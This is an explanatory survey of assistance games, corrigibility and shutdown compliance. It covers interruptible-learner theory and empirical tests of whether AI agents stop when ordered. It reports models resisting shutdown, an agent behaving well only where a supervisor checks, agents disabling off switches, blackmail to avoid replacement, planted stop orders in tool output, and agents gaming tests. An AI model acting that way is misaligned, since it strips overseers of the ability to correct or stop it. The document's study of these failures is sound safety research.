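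In an assistance game, R can learn and work at the same time. Suppose R can dig a foundation, worth 10 for any house H might want, and then build walls of stone or wood. The right material is worth 10 and the wrong one −10, and each is equally likely to be right. If R had to settle on a reward function before starting, either kind of wall would be worth 0 on average, so R could expect a total of only 10. If R can keep learning, it can dig the foundation while H starts on the walls, see which material she uses, and build with the same one, for a total of 20.

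Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance games with reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues credit them with showing that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning.

The difference also affects whether R has a reason to accept correction. If R treats its learned reward function as final, it has a fixed objective again, and a later "stop" gives it no new information about its goal.

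A difficulty specific to assistance games is that training requires calculating the true reward. This is easy in Minecraft because the training program has the blueprint. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving one model a written task and having it play the user. The assistant would see only the user's messages, and another model would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming tasks, tests hidden from the simulated user could replace the judge, so training would reward the assistant for finding bugs the user hadn't noticed.

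An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask what the user meant, and would gain nothing by fooling her if the judge knew the truth. But if the judge misunderstood the task, the assistant would learn to satisfy the judge, much as assistants can learn to exploit people's ratings in RLHF. And if the simulated user didn't behave like real people, the assistant would learn to misread them.

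*Human Compatible* and the theory behind it rely on R learning what H wants, but *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) explores how R can help without doing so. It warns that a slightly wrong reward function can lead an assistant to do direct harm. In its method, R instead tries to increase H's empowerment, meaning her ability to influence what happens, over many steps. This avoids the risk of a wrong prior over goals. But R would then need another reason to accept correction, perhaps that resisting H would reduce her influence.

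### Which assumptions each method drops

| Method | What it keeps | What it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Faster exact planning (2018) | An H who anticipates R's response, and exact beliefs | H's perfect rationality |
| AssistanceZero (2025) | Long tasks and a goal that R can't see during use | An H who adapts to R, exact beliefs and any guarantee that R's policy is optimal |
| Learning over repeated rounds (2026) | Two players who adapt to each other | The hidden reward, tasks longer than one step and the aim of earning the full reward |
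| One-round method (2026) | An optimal pair of policies and an H who teaches | Human error, and any game in which H can't signal every goal for free |

AssistanceZero comes closest to a realistic task, but it does not have the exact beliefs that the off-switch theorem relies on. If its network is overconfident, R will defer too little, as in the hotel example. Laidlaw and colleagues have released their code and models, so other researchers could check for overconfidence. Where R gives a particular block a 90% chance of being right, that block should match the blueprint about 90% of the time. They could then repeat the check just after H has corrected R, when an accurate belief matters most.

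## Whether training produces assistants that follow instructions

AssistanceZero learned to respond to corrections by playing an assistance game. Companies instead train most of today's AI assistants to comply with requests and finish tasks. Such an assistant doesn't explicitly work out what H might want, so we can't use the off-switch theorem to predict whether it will stop when she asks. Its training might still lead it to stop.

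### Learners that ignore interruptions

Early work on this question studied reinforcement learners simple enough to analyse mathematically. Suppose R earns 10 points for tidying a folder of photographs and 6 for tidying a folder of documents. H interrupts half of the photograph jobs before R earns anything, and never interrupts the document jobs. If R judges each job by the points it earns, photograph jobs are worth 5 on average, so it learns to choose documents. H has taught R to choose work she doesn't interrupt, although she only wanted to stop particular mistakes.

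In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that some learning rules avoid this problem. One is Q-learning, which values an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the best action R could take next, even if H prevents R from taking that next action. R therefore keeps valuing photographs at 10, as long as it finishes the job often enough to learn the reward. A rule called Sarsa instead uses the next action that actually happens, which lowers the value to 5. Orseau and Armstrong also found a version of Sarsa that ignores interruptions.

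*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this to other ways of overriding an agent. In its main experiment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the setting it didn't choose. Doing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either setting. If the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent gets −3.

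Each of the four algorithms was trained 100 times and learned the same policy every time. Virtual Sarsa uses the next action that R would have taken without interference, while Empirical Sarsa uses the one that happened. Evolution strategies tries out whole policies and favours those that get the most reward. The table's last column follows from the rewards above.

| Algorithm | Setting it chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
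|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and did the task properly in both settings would get an average reward of 1.8. Agents trained with evolution strategies got more by behaving well only where the supervisor checked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable even though they get the least reward, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious.

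In another test, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa mostly left an off switch alone because they ignored its effect on their actions, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. But Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa also drank a bottle of whisky, because they ignored that it would make their later moves erratic.

In an assistance game, R would learn from H's interruptions, because they would be evidence that it was handling her photographs badly. A Q-learner discards this evidence, so it will make the same mistake when she isn't there to stop it.

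### Telling language models to stop

The proofs about these algorithms cover learners that store a separate value for every action in every state. Language models don't work this way, so researchers usually test them by telling them to stop and observing what they do.

Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, published the best-known test in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and carried on. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in the first trials, OpenAI's o3 resisted in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow shutdown and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

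The full study covered 13 models and, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), more than 100,000 trials. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time without an instruction to allow it. When the user's message included that instruction, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the message said the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when the message said it took priority over every other instruction.

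Other accounts give much higher figures. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* puts Grok 4 at about 90% under the strongest wording, and *The Law of Stop* mentions rates of up to 97% for models explicitly told to allow shutdown. The instruction's position may explain the difference. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a small replication, notes that Palisade found more resistance when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

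Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, describe a follow-up by Google DeepMind. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, which is stricter than Palisade's measure. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. Compliance rose to 84% when they told it to allow shutdown, and to 100% when they said that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. Compliance stayed at 100% when they added that a newer model would replace Gemini. Given the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

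BlueDot's replication found the same pattern with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's larger sample. It never resisted in 100 runs with the clearer instructions, though that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Thorstad concludes that these results provide little support for the claim that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The results come from a single harmless task, and one model accounted for most of the failures. The results do show that a model can follow instructions well in general and still fail to follow an ordinary request to let itself be shut down.

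*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested whether agents would obey an order to halt while they were checking the health of a server. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped in none of 40 runs. They always acknowledged the order when it appeared in the conversation but finished the job anyway, and they never mentioned it when it appeared in the output of a command. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped 80% of the time.

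However, GPT-4o-mini always withdrew when a login notice forbade automated access. Perhaps models refuse a job more easily than they abandon one, although the two messages also differed in other ways. These models are old and the samples are small. Munirathinam also tested a program outside the model that ended the run as soon as the order arrived, and it worked in all 120 runs.

### Results for current models

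*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on seven recent models. The researchers took recordings of AI agents doing programming work, cut them off partway through and inserted an order to stop. They tested each model on three sets of 50 recordings, with six wordings of the order and ten positions for it, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether the order came from the person in charge.

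The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on recordings of real developers at work. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results. The third column comes from a smaller test without signatures, with 300 responses per model. In the last column, the order was hidden in a file or query result that the agent was reading, and the agent should have ignored the order.

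| Model | Failed to stop, with signatures | Failed to stop, without signatures | Stopped for a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

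Without signatures, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed real orders but also obeyed most of the fake ones. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the fake orders, but also almost a quarter of the real ones. With signatures, it obeyed every real order. The signatures may not fully explain this improvement, because the instructions that came with them also named the trusted operator and listed "stop" as an available action.

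Wording affected compliance here too. With the developers' recordings, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average failure rate. In all three sets, models complied most often when the message said the team had cancelled the task.

The results may make the models look better than they are. Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, found the benchmark transcripts very easy to identify as tests, and the developers' recordings harder. Biyani and colleagues also point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never sending the order would get a perfect score.

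Besides telling an assistant to stop, people can limit what it is authorised to do. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled an October launch after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

### Why models carry on

A model that fails to stop might be unsure which of two instructions matters more. Its training might have rewarded finishing tasks so strongly that it puts the task first. Or it might value its own survival.

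DeepMind's results favour the first explanation for the maths test. Clearer instructions removed the resistance, and all three models complied every time when the order to shut down came after they had submitted their answers. A model that valued survival would have had just as much reason to resist at that point. Gemini's written reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

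Confusion about priorities can't explain all the failures in the newer tests. In the tests with the developers' recordings, 61% of the failures came after the agent had confirmed that the order was genuine. Kimi, for example, confirmed an order and then postponed shutdown because it hadn't yet submitted its work. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.2% towards the end of a job, and agents more often said that the job was nearly finished. We would expect this if training had rewarded completed tasks.

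But these studies didn't vary the training, so they can't show that rewards for finishing caused the behaviour. The agents' explanations may not be the real causes either. On Terminal-Bench, the agents most often said that the order looked suspicious (39% of failures), but few of the agents that said this checked the signature. With the developers' recordings, 18.5% of failures came from agents that agreed to stop but chose "defer" instead of "terminate", which looks more like a misunderstanding than resistance.

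The best evidence for self-preservation comes from a different kind of test, a study by the AI company Anthropic. *The Law of Stop* reports that leading models in a simulated company blackmailed an executive in 79% to 96% of runs when they faced replacement. A comment on DeepMind's post quotes Anthropic's finding that most models still blackmailed the executive when they had no explicit goal and the replacement had the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the scenario.

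Another commenter objects that DeepMind's distinction misses the point, because Omohundro's argument never required a survival instinct, only a task that a machine can't finish once it is switched off. On this view, the maths test shows the reasoning Omohundro predicted, and clear instructions merely outweigh it. One of DeepMind's researchers replies that the problem is much easier to solve if instructions can reliably outweigh that reasoning. The important question is then whether training makes a model give priority to those instructions in situations that nobody tested.

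### Can trained deference sustain itself?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility* that training could produce assistants that follow instructions. He imagines an assistant that tries to do what H would want it to do now, which includes treating her the way she wants to be treated. People generally want an assistant to keep them informed, accept correction and switch off on request. An assistant that has learned this will defer to H even if it is wrong about many of her other preferences.

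Suppose R tries to please H but tends to leave out bad news. H tells R she wants to hear about its mistakes. R reports a few, she corrects them, and the next version is a little more honest, which helps her find more mistakes. Christiano calls this a "basin of attraction", because an assistant that starts close enough to what H wants will move closer. A machine with a fixed objective instead resists having its mistakes corrected.

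Under this argument, R has a reason to defer to H even when it is confident about her long-term goals, because one of the things she wants is to stay in control. But the argument depends on H finding out about R's faults. The evolution strategies agent learned to hide its fault from the supervisor, so she would have seen it behave well in simulation and found nothing to correct.

R may also stop deferring in a situation unlike any in its training. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about this risk. They assume that R is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training, and consider a new situation where R can shut down or keep going. For each reward function that favours shutting down, they construct another that fits the training equally well but favours keeping going. They do this by swapping the reward for being off with the reward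 for a state that R can keep returning to. If R gives enough weight to future rewards, the chance that it shuts down is therefore at most one half, and this chance falls as the number of such states grows.

Thorstad rejects the assumption. He argues that models learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either. Similarly, a model that has learned to honour requests to stop should usually honour new ones. But he accepts that including more such requests in training could make models safer.

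*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves conditions under which policies that shut down in one setting will also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every policy that comes close to earning the maximum reward shuts down within N steps on average. In a sufficiently similar setting, policies that come even closer to the maximum will shut down within N + 1 steps, as long as they don't "play dead". Playing dead means entering a state that looks almost like shutdown but that R can leave, such as a sleep mode it can wake itself from. If the new setting contains such a state, even a tiny change can produce a policy that never shuts down.

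Their theorem covers only small changes, and it allows R to resist for a while before shutting down. Tests of current models suggest that trained compliance usually carries over to new settings, but unevenly. Qwen's failure rate was 0.9% on SWE-bench and 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. Both consist of programming tasks, though the two tests gave the order in different ways. Other models refused dangerous requests in chat and then carried them out with a robot arm. To rely on Christiano's argument, a developer would need to show that correction keeps working across differences like these.

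### How these results bear on the theory

The shutdown tests don't directly test the off-switch theorem, because nobody measured how uncertain the models were about what the user wanted, or how strongly they treated the shutdown order as evidence of what the user wanted.

The theorem may not even predict compliance in Palisade's first condition. A program announced the shutdown, and the models had no reason to think that a person had found a problem with their work. In the off-switch game, R has no reason to wait for a switch that operates at random. Thorstad makes a related point with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when he asks. He sees the lesson of CIRL in the fact that the dog's preference before the request doesn't tell us what it will do afterwards.

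Some results fit the idea that models treat messages as evidence about what the user wants. Models complied most with the message that the team had cancelled the task, which meant that finishing it was no longer useful. But a model that had simply learned to follow the clearest instruction might do the same. When Kimi received an order to stop because it had almost used up its budget, it replied that it needed to apply its fix quickly. It responded to the order without obeying it, like the assistant that deletes files faster when H types "stop".

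The theory assumes that R knows the order comes from H, and the planted orders violate this assumption. In the photograph example, R values finishing the job at 0.40 before it sees a message and at −1.02 after a careful H types "stop". If R thinks there is a probability q that the message is really from her, finishing is worth 0.40(1 − q) − 1.02q, so R should stop if q is above about 0.28. A signature helps by raising q. An assistant that obeys every message has no such threshold, so anyone who can get text into its input can stop it.

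### Comparing an uncertain assistant with an obedient one

Researchers could test whether uncertainty adds anything to obedience by training two assistants from the same language model on the same tasks. They would train the first in an assistance game with simulated users whose goals it can't see, and check that its probabilities are accurate. They would give the second a fixed reward for the task and train it to obey every order to stop. A third assistant could use Nayebi's ranked utilities. The table shows what we should expect from the first two.

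| Situation | Uncertain assistant | Obedient assistant |
|---|---|---|
| H sees a problem and orders a stop | Stops | Stops |
| A timer orders a stop at random, and R knows this | Carries on if the job seems worthwhile | Stops |
| R is almost certain that the job is good, and H often makes mistakes | Carries on | Stops |
| R's model leaves out what H cares about | May carry on | Stops |
| R is unsure about a harmful plan, and H has said nothing | Asks first | Goes ahead |

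The second row would show whether the first assistant responds to the information in an order. If it stopped as readily for the timer as for H, its training would have taught it only to obey. The last row shows a weakness of the obedient assistant, which can cause harm before H knows that she needs to say anything.

Researchers would then repeat the test with unfamiliar tasks and tools, and with faults that neither training team knew about. They would have to let both assistants influence whether the order arrives, or they would miss the kind of manipulation that ShutdownMod can't detect. They should also measure how each user fares overall, since an assistant that stops at every false alarm could score perfectly on compliance but leave the user with half-finished work.
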